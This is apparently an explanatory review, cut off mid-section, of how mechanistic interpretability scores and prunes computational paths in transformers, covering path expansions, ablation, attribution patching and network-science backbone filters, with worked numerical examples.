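# How much of a neural network's behavior its strongest computational paths explain

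## Neural networks as graphs of paths

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple numerical operations. Training on examples sets its adjustable numbers, called weights, but doesn't reveal how the finished function works. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain this by finding which internal parts of a network produce a given behavior and how. Much of this research treats the network as a graph of connected components, where numbers enter as input, pass along the connections, and leave as a prediction. A path is one chain of connections from input to output. A modern language model has far more paths than anyone could inspect, so researchers usually look for the few that contribute most and offer those as the explanation. How good that explanation is depends on what the other paths do.

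### Inside a transformer

Almost all of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each position in the text has its own vector throughout the network, and each layer changes that vector only by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added.

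Two types of layer alternate. An attention layer moves information between positions using several attention heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, called the attention pattern, and adds a weighted average of vectors from those positions to the stream. The head computes the pattern by matching a "query" vector at the receiving position against a "key" vector at each source position. A third vector, the "value", holds the content that moves. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary.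 The softmax function converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to one.

Since components only add to the stream, the input of any component is the sum of what all earlier components put there. The computational graph follows almost directly from this. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses attention heads and MLP layers as the nodes, with an edge between two nodes whenever the output of one can contribute to the other, even across many layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a popular test case, has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it, treating each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

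Finer-grained graphs of a model are much larger. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) gives every token position its own nodes and treats each head's link between two positions as an edge. For a prompt of 100 tokens, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads then has a graph of 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges. Li and Subramani used single neurons as nodes, which gave between 229,376 and 350,208 nodes for models of two to four billion parameters. Because a model has no single correct graph, a statement such as "1% of the graph" means little unless the graph is specified.

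### Counting the paths

The path view came from image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image classifiers in which every block adds its output to its own input:

y_i = y_(i−1) + f_i(y_(i−1))

A path can go through each block f_i or around it, so a network with L blocks has 2^L paths. A string of L ones and zeros identifies each path. Deleting a block removes the half of the paths that go through it.

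Veit and colleagues used this to explain an odd experimental result. They took a trained network of 54 blocks and deleted blocks without any retraining. Removing a single block made no noticeable difference, except for a modest effect at the few blocks that shrink the image. Removing any one layer from VGG, a conventional network with a single route, brought accuracy down to chance. With ten blocks gone, 2^44 of the 2^54 routes remain, roughly one in a thousand, and yet the error rate stayed around 0.2. A raw count of paths is evidently a poor guide to how much each one matters. The routes also differed greatly in how much of the training signal they carried. More than 95% of them pass through 19 to 35 blocks, but routes longer than about 20 blocks contributed almost nothing to the gradient, the quantity that training uses to adjust the weights. (That is a finding about training. It doesn't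 show that the long routes are idle when the finished network runs.)

Each transformer layer has an attention block and an MLP block, and a route can go through or skip each one. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks, so it has 2^24, or about 17 million, routes. If heads are counted separately, a route can take any of 12 heads or skip attention at each layer, then take or skip the MLP. That gives 26 options per layer and 26^12, or close to 10^17, routes across the 12 layers. Token positions increase the count further, because a route may come from a different earlier token each time it passes through a head.

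### When the output is a sum over paths

Counting routes is easy. Saying how much of the output came by each of them is possible only in special cases, and the simplest is a network whose blocks are linear, meaning that each just multiplies by a matrix. Let the first block add A times the stream and the second add M times the stream. Starting from a vector v, and writing I for the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged, the result is

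(I + M)(I + A)v = v + Av + Mv + MAv

Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, uses this identity for an attention block followed by an MLP block. The four terms correspond to the four possible routes: around both blocks, through attention only, through the MLP only, and through both. For example, with single numbers v = 1, A = 0.5 and M = −0.4 in place of matrices, the terms are 1, 0.5, −0.4 and −0.2, which sum to 0.9. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, give the general case, in which L linear blocks produce exactly 2^L terms, one for each subset of the blocks.

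Even in this example, the strongest paths alone don't give the correct output. The two largest terms add up to 1.5, well above the true output of 0.9, because the two weaker paths are negative.

Now suppose the second block is nonlinear and returns x − 1 if x is greater than 1, and zero otherwise. The stream carries 1 from the input and 0.5 from the first block. The second block returns zero for either number alone but 0.5 for their sum, so that output can't be attributed to either route alone. As Chen and colleagues point out, the forward computation of a nonlinear network splits exactly into only one term per block plus the embedding, so the number of terms grows linearly with depth rather than exponentially. The wiring still contains 2^L routes, but the output is no longer a sum of 2^L separate contributions.

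In a real transformer, this happens in three places. The MLP's nonlinear function behaves much like the toy block. Attention patterns depend on the stream at both the receiving and the source position, and softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, so a contribution from one path can change how much of everything else a head moves. Normalization divides the vector by a measure of its size before each layer, so the effect of each contribution depends on the total of all the others.

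One response is to approximate. *On residual network depth* (Dherin and Munn, 2025) proves an expansion of nonlinear residual networks in which the number of terms grows as 2^n for n blocks. The term for a route through two blocks applies a linear approximation of the second block, rather than the block itself, to the output of the first. The terms for longer routes involve higher derivatives that are hard to interpret. The expansions of Chen and colleagues have an explicit error term, which in general does not vanish however many orders one includes.

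The other response is to freeze the nonlinear parts, which is how Elhage and colleagues brought the path view to transformers. They run the model once to record its attention patterns, then run it again with those patterns held fixed. They studied simplified models with no MLP layers and set normalization aside, so fixing the attention patterns makes the logits a linear function of the tokens and the sum over paths exact. For a one-layer model, the sum has one term per attention head plus a direct term, which runs from the embedding straight to the unembedding and captures facts such as "Obama" often following "Barack". Two-layer models add a term for every chain of two heads.

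Each of those chains looked weak, but Elhage and colleagues saw that they might still matter in aggregate. To check, they ran a two-layer model repeatedly with its attention patterns frozen, each time removing all paths beyond a certain length, and measured how much the predictions got worse. The chains mattered little even together, though the researchers caution that larger models may differ. The test covered only chains in which one head passes on content that another head has moved. The model's most interesting behavior came from a first-layer head that changed the attention patterns of second-layer heads, which could then find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Because the patterns were frozen, the test did not measure this influence. It also left out MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

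*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) later extends the freezing to full models. It holds both the attention weights and the MLP activations at the values they took on one prompt, which turns the whole model into a single linear graph. The contributions add up correctly, but on a task with a known mechanism, components in the first layer received large credit on every prompt, including those without the task. A large contribution therefore doesn't prove that the behavior needs the component, and researchers have to intervene on the model to find out whether it does.

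### Circuits and features

A circuit is a subgraph that researchers propose as the explanation of one behavior. Everything in the model outside the circuit is the remainder. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the classic example, a circuit for how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to". The right answer is "Anna", the name that occurs once. The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Some groups detect that a name is repeated, some suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. The other 118 heads are in the remainder.

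Heads and neurons are convenient nodes because they are already parts of the architecture, but they make poor units of meaning because a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). A popular hypothesis, superposition, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activity, with only a few concepts active at once. A feature is a learned unit meant to match one such concept. Researchers mostly obtain features by training a small auxiliary network. A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce a layer's activity from a large set of candidate units, only a few of which may be active on any one input. A transcoder has the same design but learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it can replace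 the layer.

That substitution is useful for path sums. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLP layers with transcoder features and froze attention patterns and normalization, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear again for a single prompt. The replacement introduces reconstruction error. An 18-layer model with its MLP layers replaced gave the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of a set of test prompts. To make the graph match the original model on a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes, which stand for the activity that the features failed to reconstruct. The totals are then correct, but nobody knows what the error nodes contain.

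### Ablation

Researchers test a circuit by ablation, which means disabling part of the model and observing its behavior. Ablation methods differ in what they substitute for the missing activity. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average activity over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the component's activity on a different input, usually one very similar to the original.

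The three methods remove different things. *Thinking Sparks!*, a 2025 study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If a head adds nearly the same vector on every input, later layers have adjusted to that constant, so zeroing it can severely disrupt the model even if the head has nothing to do with the task. Hanna and colleagues repeat a warning against zero ablation for this reason and use resampling instead. In the keys example, the twin sentence might have "Ben" where "Tom" appears the second time, which leaves Anna and Tom about equally likely as answers. For each edge in the circuit, the receiving node gets the sending node's output from the current run; for every other edge, it gets the output from the twin. Whatever the two sentences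 have in common, including most of the grammar, therefore still reaches the output through edges outside the circuit. A circuit that passes this test explains the choice between two names but can explain very little about why the model predicts a name at all.

The choice of ablation method affects results substantially. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) retested the circuit of Wang and colleagues and found that resample ablation gave systematically lower scores than mean ablation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits in models with at least 410 million parameters had at most 0.5% accuracy under zero ablation of individual edges, but 35 to 90% under zero ablation of whole source components. Researchers have not settled on a standard. Li and Subramani's main experiments use zero ablation, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*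 (2026) uses mean ablation.

### Stating the question

"How much do the strongest paths explain?" has an answer only after several choices. Write M(x) for the full model's output on input x, and C(x) for its output when the remainder is ablated in some stated way. The task is to find, among all subgraphs C no larger than a budget s, the one that minimizes

the average over inputs x of d(M(x), C(x))

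where d measures how far apart the two outputs are. Every symbol conceals a decision. The behavior enters through d: work on the name task typically compares the logits of two names, whereas Kervadec and colleagues compare probabilities across the entire vocabulary, which is far more demanding. The average runs over a chosen set of inputs, perhaps a thousand sentences from one template or perhaps ordinary prose, and a subgraph can do well on average while failing badly on a handful of them. The budget may count heads, edges or features. Since nobody can search all subgraphs of a large model, researchers settle for a ranking by some measure of path strength and keep the top of the list.

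For each of six tasks, Hanna and colleagues looked for a circuit with 1 to 2% of GPT-2 small's edges that recovers at least 85% of the model's performance. They measured this while all edges outside the circuit carried activity from a paired input.

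## What makes a path strong

Researchers rank edges or paths by giving each one a score. Some methods compare an edge's contribution with the total it is added to. Others change the edge and measure, or estimate, how much the output changes. The methods often agree, but they sometimes rank the same edges differently.

### Shares of a sum

Every node's input is a sum of vectors, so one option is to ask how much of the sum each edge supplies. The size of the vector is a poor guide, because a large vector can point away from the total or cancel against another. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use closeness to the total instead. If a node receives the vectors z_1 to z_m, with sum y, then

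proximity(z_j, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z_j − y‖, 0)

where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. The importance of an edge is its proximity divided by the combined proximity of all the node's inputs. With the single numbers 3 and 1 as inputs, y is 4, the proximities are 3 and 1, and the shares are 3/4 and 1/4.

The search starts at the final node, keeps every incoming edge whose importance exceeds a threshold (0.04 in one example), and repeats the step at the other end of each kept edge until it reaches the embeddings. It needs only one forward pass (one ordinary run of the model). On 50 examples of the name task, the search took 5 seconds, while ACDC, an automated search that intervenes on edges one at a time, took 8 minutes.

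The weakness is that each share is local, so an edge can supply most of a node's input even if the node doesn't affect the answer. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, used the method to rank the input tokens of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then erased either the top-ranked tokens or all the others, and measured the probability of the correct answer. The ranking did worse than a random one on two of three datasets. The experiment tested tokens rather than edges, but it suggests that a large share of the flow can explain little of the model's answer.

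Direct logit attribution compares each component with the answer itself. If a component adds the vector c to the stream at the last position, and u_t is the unembedding vector of token t, then

direct effect on t = c · u_t

With the final normalization held fixed, these effects add up to the logit, and computing them again takes only one forward pass. But the score leaves out how later layers use c, so it is least informative about early layers, as Jantsch and colleagues note. The first-layer head described earlier, which affects where second-layer heads attend, could score near zero.

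### Changing an edge and measuring the output

Interventions pick up the indirect effects too. In activation patching, researchers run the model on a clean input but give one edge the activity it had on a corrupted input, such as the twin sentence with a different name. For an output measure L, the score of edge e is

L(clean input, with e set to e_corr) − L(clean input)

This includes every route from the edge to the output, even those that work by changing attention patterns, but it takes too much computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) gives the requirement as two forward passes per edge per sample. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small and 1,000 sentences, that is about 65 million passes.

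The score also depends on the corrupted input, because a comparison between two inputs can miss a mechanism that both use. In the greater-than task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 41. The usual corrupted version changes 41 to 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the heads that mattered for the original sentence mattered just as much for this version, presumably because the model still has to avoid "00". When the starting year ended in 00, the "greater-than" heads became less important.

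Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replace the intervention with an estimate from the slope of L. Their method, edge attribution patching or EAP, scores an edge as

(e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e, with the gradient taken on the clean input

A single backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradient for all edges. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore score every edge in the graph for one pair of inputs.

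EAP's estimates are rough. On a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores matched measured effects only weakly (R² = 0.27) and overstated them by about a factor of two. Even so, EAP recovered circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, which suggests that finding roughly the right edges is easier than measuring their effects.

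A worse failure occurs where L is flat. Suppose L equals the value on an edge up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything higher, and the edge carries 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers L by 1. The slope at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. Hanna and colleagues designed EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, for this case. It blends the embeddings of the two inputs in m steps and averages the gradient over the blends:

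(e_corr − e_clean) · (1/m) · Σ_k ∂L/∂e at step k

With m = 5, the edge in the example takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first value and 0 at the others, so the average slope is 0.2 and the score is −0.6. More steps bring the score closer to the true value of −1. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, which takes roughly five times as much compute as EAP.

They also measured the true effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on six tasks. On each task, EAP-IG scores correlated with the measured effects at above 0.8, and EAP scores correlated less strongly. Yet EAP-IG did not consistently have smaller errors, and over all edges its ranking was further from the measured ranking than EAP's. Its advantage was among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit. On subject-verb agreement, EAP missed the crucial edge from the embedding to the first MLP layer.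 When the researchers took EAP's top 100 edges, or even its top 200, and removed the dead ends, no edges remained.

EAP-IG has its own flaw. It multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the edge's activity, as if the activity changed at a constant rate between the two inputs. For example, an output might be the sum of two branches, with the input x going from 0 to 1. The first branch adds x, and the second carries a = x² and adds 1.2a². Patching the first changes the output by 1, and patching the second changes it by 1.2, but EAP-IG gives them scores with magnitudes of 1 and 0.8, which puts them in the wrong order. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) prove in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that this can happen, and that a related score, conductance, always orders such branches correctly. Conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activity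 during that step and adds up the results, which gives 1.2 for the second branch. The proof covers outputs that are sums of separate branches, and a real transformer only partly fits that description.

### Following a whole path

An edge score mixes together all the paths that use the edge. To separate them, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. A network with two blocks, f_0 and f_1, has four paths:

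output = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0

If all four copies of the input are the same, the network computes the same output as the original. Changing x_3 alone corrupts only the path that goes through both blocks. To test a claim that certain paths matter, researchers keep the clean input on those paths and put a corrupted input on all the others. The proportion explained is 100% if the output never changes, and 0% if the result is no better than corrupting every path under study.

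Path patching tests a list of paths that somebody has already proposed. Isolating Path Effects, or IPE, searches for them. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, follow a change along a single path, node by node. If node a normally receives x_a and the corrupted input would give it x′_a, the change passes from a to b and on to c as follows:

Δ_a = f_a(x′_a) − f_a(x_a)

Δ_b = f_b(x_b + Δ_a) − f_b(x_b)

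Δ_c = f_c(x_c + Δ_b) − f_c(x_c)

Every node otherwise keeps its normal input, so no other path changes. Ordinary edge patching would let the change at b spread to everything after it. Scoring one path requires running only the nodes on it, but there are far too many paths to score them all. The search therefore works backward from the output and extends a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that extending a path never increases its effect. The number of paths to check, and so the compute required, grows exponentially as the threshold falls.

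Brunello and colleagues compare several methods on a public benchmark that builds circuits of many sizes from each set of scores. The last two columns give the average gap between these circuits and the full model on the name task (zero is perfect).

| Method | What it scores | Cost for one pair of inputs | Gap, GPT-2 small | Gap, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | nothing | none | 0.75 | 0.72 |
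| Information flow routes | closeness to the sum | one forward pass | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Edge patching | measured effect of one edge | at least one forward pass per edge | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | change times gradient | two forward passes, one backward | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG (blending internal activity) | change times average gradient | several times EAP or more | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| IPE | measured effect of one path | a partial run for each path | 0.02 | 0.57 |

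In the small model, measured effects and gradient estimates do about equally well. In Qwen, the estimates do much better, although they only approximate what edge patching measures. Scoring each edge accurately on its own evidently doesn't guarantee a good set of edges. Brunello and colleagues suspect that IPE found too few edges in the larger model. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to IPE. The benchmark accepts only edge scores, so each edge received the summed scores of all paths through it, which discards the information about individual paths that makes the method distinctive.

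### Adding up all the paths

In an attribution graph, it is possible to add up every path without listing any. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

a_s · w_(s→t)

where a_s is the activity of s and w is the strength of the frozen linear connection between them. The weights can be positive or negative, and the weights entering a feature add up to its total input. Computing them takes roughly one backward pass for each active feature, and around a hundred features are active at each token.

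Ameisen and colleagues turn these weights into a measure of influence. They take the absolute value of every weight (or set negative weights to zero), then divide each result by the total for its receiving node, so that the node's inputs add up to 1. The results form a matrix A, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of the entries along it.

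Matrix multiplication does the adding up. An entry of A² multiplies the two steps of each two-edge path between a pair of nodes and sums over all the possible nodes in between. A³ does the same for three-edge paths, and so on. The total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

Multiplying out gives (I − A)(I + A + A² + … + Aⁿ) = I − Aⁿ⁺¹. The graph has no loops, so no path is longer than the number of nodes, and Aⁿ⁺¹ is zero once n is large enough. It follows that

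B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

This example uses a graph of four nodes: an input x, two features f and g, and an output y. Each cell below shows the signed weight, then the normalized share.

| Receiving node | From x | From f | From g |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 2 → 1 | | |
| g | 3 → 0.75 | −1 → 0.25 | |
| y | 1 → 0.2 | 2 → 0.4 | −2 → 0.4 |

Four paths lead from x to y. The direct one has strength 0.2, the one through f alone has 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, the one through g alone has 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, and the one through f and then g has 0.4 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.1. They add up to 1, as they must when x is the only source, so the strongest path carries 40% of the influence. In B, f has an influence of 0.5 on y (0.4 directly and 0.1 through g), and g has an influence of 0.4. These scores don't include signs, so they don't show that g lowers the output or that f raises it both directly and by lowering g.

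Ameisen and colleagues use these scores to prune their graphs, so they checked the scores against interventions. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output changed. Influence predicted the change better than the direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activity. Influence also had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of one feature on another. These tests held attention patterns fixed, as the graphs do, so they can't detect influence that works by changing those patterns.

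The paths also depend on which features the researchers have trained. The average path from input to output was 3.7 edges long with a separate transcoder for each layer, and 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers. For a prompt about Copenhagen, the graph from the per-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The graph from the cross-layer transcoders replaced this chain with features in the first layer.

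### Where the measures disagree

Suppose three edges contribute +5, −5 and +1 to a node, for a sum of 1. By absolute weight, the first two edges each have 5/11 of the influence and the third has 1/11. If negative weights are set to zero, the shares are 5/6, 0 and 1/6. By proximity to the sum, the third edge has all the influence because its contribution equals the sum. Patching each edge with zero changes the sum by 5, 5 and 1 in absolute value.

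Each of these answers is partly right. Removing the +5 edge alone would change the sum from 1 to −4, so that edge matters. Removing both large edges would leave the sum at 1. They may do nothing useful, or they may have opposing effects that cancel on this prompt but not on another. A cutoff that keeps only one of them is dangerous because it would change the sum by 5.

Real circuits contain such brakes, including heads in the name task that lower the score of the correct name. Hanna and colleagues keep them by ranking edges by absolute score, although they note that choosing only the most positive edges would give a circuit that performs better. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that the absolute ranking can select too many negative edges, which makes the circuit match the model less closely. On validation data for the name task, reserving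 part of the budget for positive edges reduced the gap from 0.041 to 0.022 in GPT-2 small but increased it from 0.056 to 0.061 in Gemma-2. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, a 2026 study of individual weights, also warns that absolute rankings can mix connections with opposite effects.

Now suppose that nothing cancels, and an output depends on one path of strength 0.3 and 1,000 paths of strength 0.0007 each. The first path is more than 400 times as strong as any other and would rank first, but it supplies only 30% of the total because the weak paths add up to 0.7. A search with a threshold of 0.001 would find only that path and miss most of the effect. The influence matrix B includes the weak paths, but each entry is only a total and would be the same if one path supplied all of it. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to compare the strongest paths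 with the total, which few rankings report.

Two paths that work only together are even harder to score, because there is no correct way to divide the credit. The toy block from the previous section (x − 1 above 1, otherwise zero) returned 0.5 for contributions of 1 and 0.5 together, but zero for either alone. Patching with zeros therefore gives each a score of magnitude 0.5, and these add up to twice the output. EAP gives them 1 and 0.5. Integrated gradients, with enough steps, give them 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to 0.5. But that 2:1 split only reflects the sizes of the contributions, even though both are equally necessary for the output.

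Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied a two-layer model without MLP layers, focusing on the heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. They proposed a simple set of paths for each of the heads' three inputs. They tested one input at a time, corrupting the other paths into that input and leaving the remaining two inputs alone. The proportion explained was 64.1% for the value, 48.7% for the query and 53.3% for the key. When they restricted all three inputs together, it fell to 28.2%.

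The separate losses of 35.9, 51.3 and 46.7 points add up to 133.9, far more than the joint loss of 71.8. Each simplification looks tolerable alone, but the separate tests predict the joint result badly. Some of the difference may come from the measure, which averages absolute changes in loss, so errors in opposite directions can cancel when the simplifications are combined. The next test added paths in which a first-layer head reads the token at its own position and passes it on. Each of these paths is minor compared with the direct one, but together they raised the joint result to 48.6%.

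### Scores that change sign

In practice, an edge's score is an average over a sample of inputs, although all these examples treat it as a fixed number. Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching scores for every edge of GPT-2 small on the name task and found that they varied widely from one sentence to another. EAP added further error. Wu and colleagues found that different sentence templates for the same task could activate different circuits.

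An edge can seem to help on one sample of the data and hurt on another. Nikankin and colleagues computed EAP-IG scores on ten resampled versions of a dataset. For GPT-2 small on the name task, 9.1% of edges had a positive score in at least one version and a negative score in another. For Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, 6.5% did.

Each of those scores was an average over a full-sized sample drawn with replacement from the same data. Edges could change sign much more often between individual prompts, which the figures don't measure. But the count includes every edge whose average score is larger than one millionth in absolute value, so many of the unstable edges may be so weak that their sign is mostly noise. Such edges would rarely get into a small circuit.

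Nikankin and colleagues tried dropping edges whose scores had an uncertain sign. On validation data, this improved circuits chosen to perform the task as well as possible in all six combinations of model and task. For circuits meant to match the full model, it more than doubled the gap from the full model in three of the six combinations. For GPT-2 small on the name task, the gap rose from 0.041 to 0.097. The filter also removes negative edges that the model uses, and edges with unreliable scores can still be part of how the model works.

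## Backbones: how network science reduces a weighted graph

After scoring the edges, researchers need a rule for choosing which to keep. Most circuit methods keep the edges with the highest absolute scores. Network science, which studies systems such as airline routes, food webs and trade as graphs, has developed many alternatives because its graphs are often too dense to read. These methods produce a backbone, a sparse subgraph that preserves a stated property of the whole network, such as its heaviest connections, its shortest routes or each node's total weight. A method that preserves one of these properties can destroy another. Nobody designed these methods to preserve what a network computes, so we need separate evidence that they work on neural networks.

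### Cutoffs and trees

A global threshold keeps every edge whose weight exceeds a fixed value. It discards all lighter edges, even one that is a node's only connection. Weights in real networks often span several orders of magnitude, and heavy edges tend to cluster around the same nodes, so one cutoff can leave one region untouched and erase another. Coscia (2021), in *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist*, describes a Twitter network in which 82% of the edges have the smallest possible weight, so even the mildest cutoff would remove all of them. Yassin, Haidar and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation Tool for Backbone Extraction Techniques in Weighted Complex Networks*, compared backbones of a network of 382 US airports, with routes weighted by passenger numbers. The heaviest 10% of routes, which a global threshold would keep, reached only 37% of the airports.

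A maximum spanning tree keeps every node connected. The algorithm goes through the edges from heaviest to lightest and adds each one unless it would close a loop. For a connected network of n nodes, the resulting tree has n − 1 edges. In the comparison by Yassin and colleagues, the tree reached all the airports with 3% of the routes but carried only 18% of the passengers. A tree contains exactly one path between any two nodes, so it discards every alternative path. If a neural network had several paths that could each produce the same behavior, it would lose all but one of them.

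### The disparity filter

In *Extracting the multiscale backbone of complex weighted networks*, Serrano, Boguñá and Vespignani (2009) compare each edge with the other edges at the same node. An edge of weight w has a share p = w/s, where s is the total weight of the node's edges. Their disparity filter keeps the edge if a share that large would rarely arise by chance.

"Chance" has an exact meaning here. Take a stick of length 1, which stands for the node's total weight, and cut it at k − 1 random points, so that each of the node's k edges gets one piece. The piece at the left end is longer than p only if every cut lands to the right of p. Each cut does so with probability 1 − p, and the cuts are independent, so

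p-value = (1 − p)^(k−1)

All the pieces have the same distribution, so the formula applies to every edge. The filter keeps an edge if its p-value is below a chosen level, such as 0.05.

In a neural network, it is natural to apply this filter at the receiving node, where an edge's share is the fraction of the node's input it supplies. Suppose a node has five inputs, one with a share of 0.6 and four with shares of 0.1. The large input has a p-value of 0.4⁴ = 0.026, so the filter keeps it. The small ones each have a p-value of 0.9⁴ = 0.66, so the filter drops them. Now suppose a node has 100 inputs with equal shares of 0.01. Each has a p-value of 0.99⁹⁹ = 0.37. Because no edge stands out from the others, the filter drops them all, even though together they supply the node's entire input.

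Solving for the share shows how large an edge must be to pass at the 0.05 level:

p > 1 − 0.05^(1/(k−1))

The minimum share is 0.53 for five inputs and 0.03 for 100. When k is large, it is about three times an equal share, so at most about a third of a node's inputs can pass. With five inputs, only one can pass. If two inputs supply 45% each and the other three divide the rest, the two large ones each have a p-value of 0.55⁴ = 0.09, and the filter drops all five. A node with two redundant inputs could easily have this pattern.

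In an undirected network, Serrano and colleagues test each edge at both ends and keep it if it passes at either one, which protects the connections of small nodes. In a directed network, they compare each edge with the other outgoing edges at its source and with the other incoming edges at its destination, and keep it if it passes either test.

They tried the filter on 1,078 US airports joined by 11,890 routes, weighted by the number of passengers in 2006.

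| Level | Edges kept | Nodes kept | Weight kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24% | 77% | 94% |
| 0.05 | 17% | 66% | 83% |
| 0.01 | 12% | 59% | 65% |
| 0.003 | 9% | 54% | 51% |

At the 0.05 level, the backbone keeps a sixth of the routes, which carry most of the passengers, but loses a third of the airports. For a food web from Florida Bay, the backbone at the same level keeps 16% of the edges, 97% of the nodes and 72% of the weight.

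For comparison, if the weights at a node with many edges were random pieces of a stick, a test at that node would keep about 5% of the edges and 20% of the weight. The airport weights are much more concentrated. Serrano and colleagues acknowledge that the filter suits only networks with very uneven weights, and they provide a way to check. For each node, they add up the squares of the edges' shares of the weight and multiply by k, the number of edges. The result is 1 if all the edges are equal and k if one edge has all the weight. Random cutting gives an average of 2k/(k + 1), which is just under 2 for a large k.

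### Allowing for hubs

The disparity filter tends to keep connections to hubs. Coscia illustrates this with made-up figures for travel between New York and a small town in Louisiana. The link carries 1,000 travelers, far below New York's average of 10,000 per link but twice the town's average of 500. It therefore passes the filter's test at the town's end, even though almost any town would have a relatively strong link to a city that size.

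The noise-corrected filter, which Coscia and Neffke (2017) introduced in *Network Backboning with Noisy Data*, takes both ends into account:

expected weight = (total sent by i × total received by j) / total weight in the network

If i sends 100 units, j receives 200 and the network's total is 1,000, the expected weight of the edge from i to j is 20. An observed weight of 30 is 1.5 times the expected value. The filter converts this ratio to a scale centered on zero, estimates the standard deviation of the converted value, and keeps the edge if that value is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above zero. A threshold of 1.64 roughly matches a significance level of 0.05. The filter preserves unexpectedly strong links, often between minor nodes, and discards links that are strong only because one end is a hub.

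Coscia and Neffke tested the noise-corrected filter on six networks that link countries through ties such as trade, migration and flights. They fitted simple models that predict an edge's weight from variables such as the distance between the two countries. In all six networks, the models fitted the noise-corrected backbone better than the full network. The disparity filter and the global threshold each improved the fit in only two. This is good evidence that the noise-corrected filter removes noise from such data. But the test measures how well a simple model predicts the weights of the surviving edges, and a neural network's behavior may depend on edges whose weights such a model predicts poorly.

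The choice of units can also change the result. A simpler version of the filter treats the network's total weight as a number of random draws. In the example, the chance of at least 30 successes in 1,000 draws, each with a success probability of 0.02, is about 0.02. If the same flows are expressed in units ten times as large, the filter instead calculates the chance of at least 3 successes in 100 draws, which is 0.32. The edge would pass in the original units but fail in the larger ones. Coscia says the filter works only for counts, such as trips or migrants. These have a natural unit, but attribution scores do not.

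### Keeping the shortest routes

Other methods select edges by the routes they belong to. These methods first convert strength into distance, so that stronger edges are shorter.

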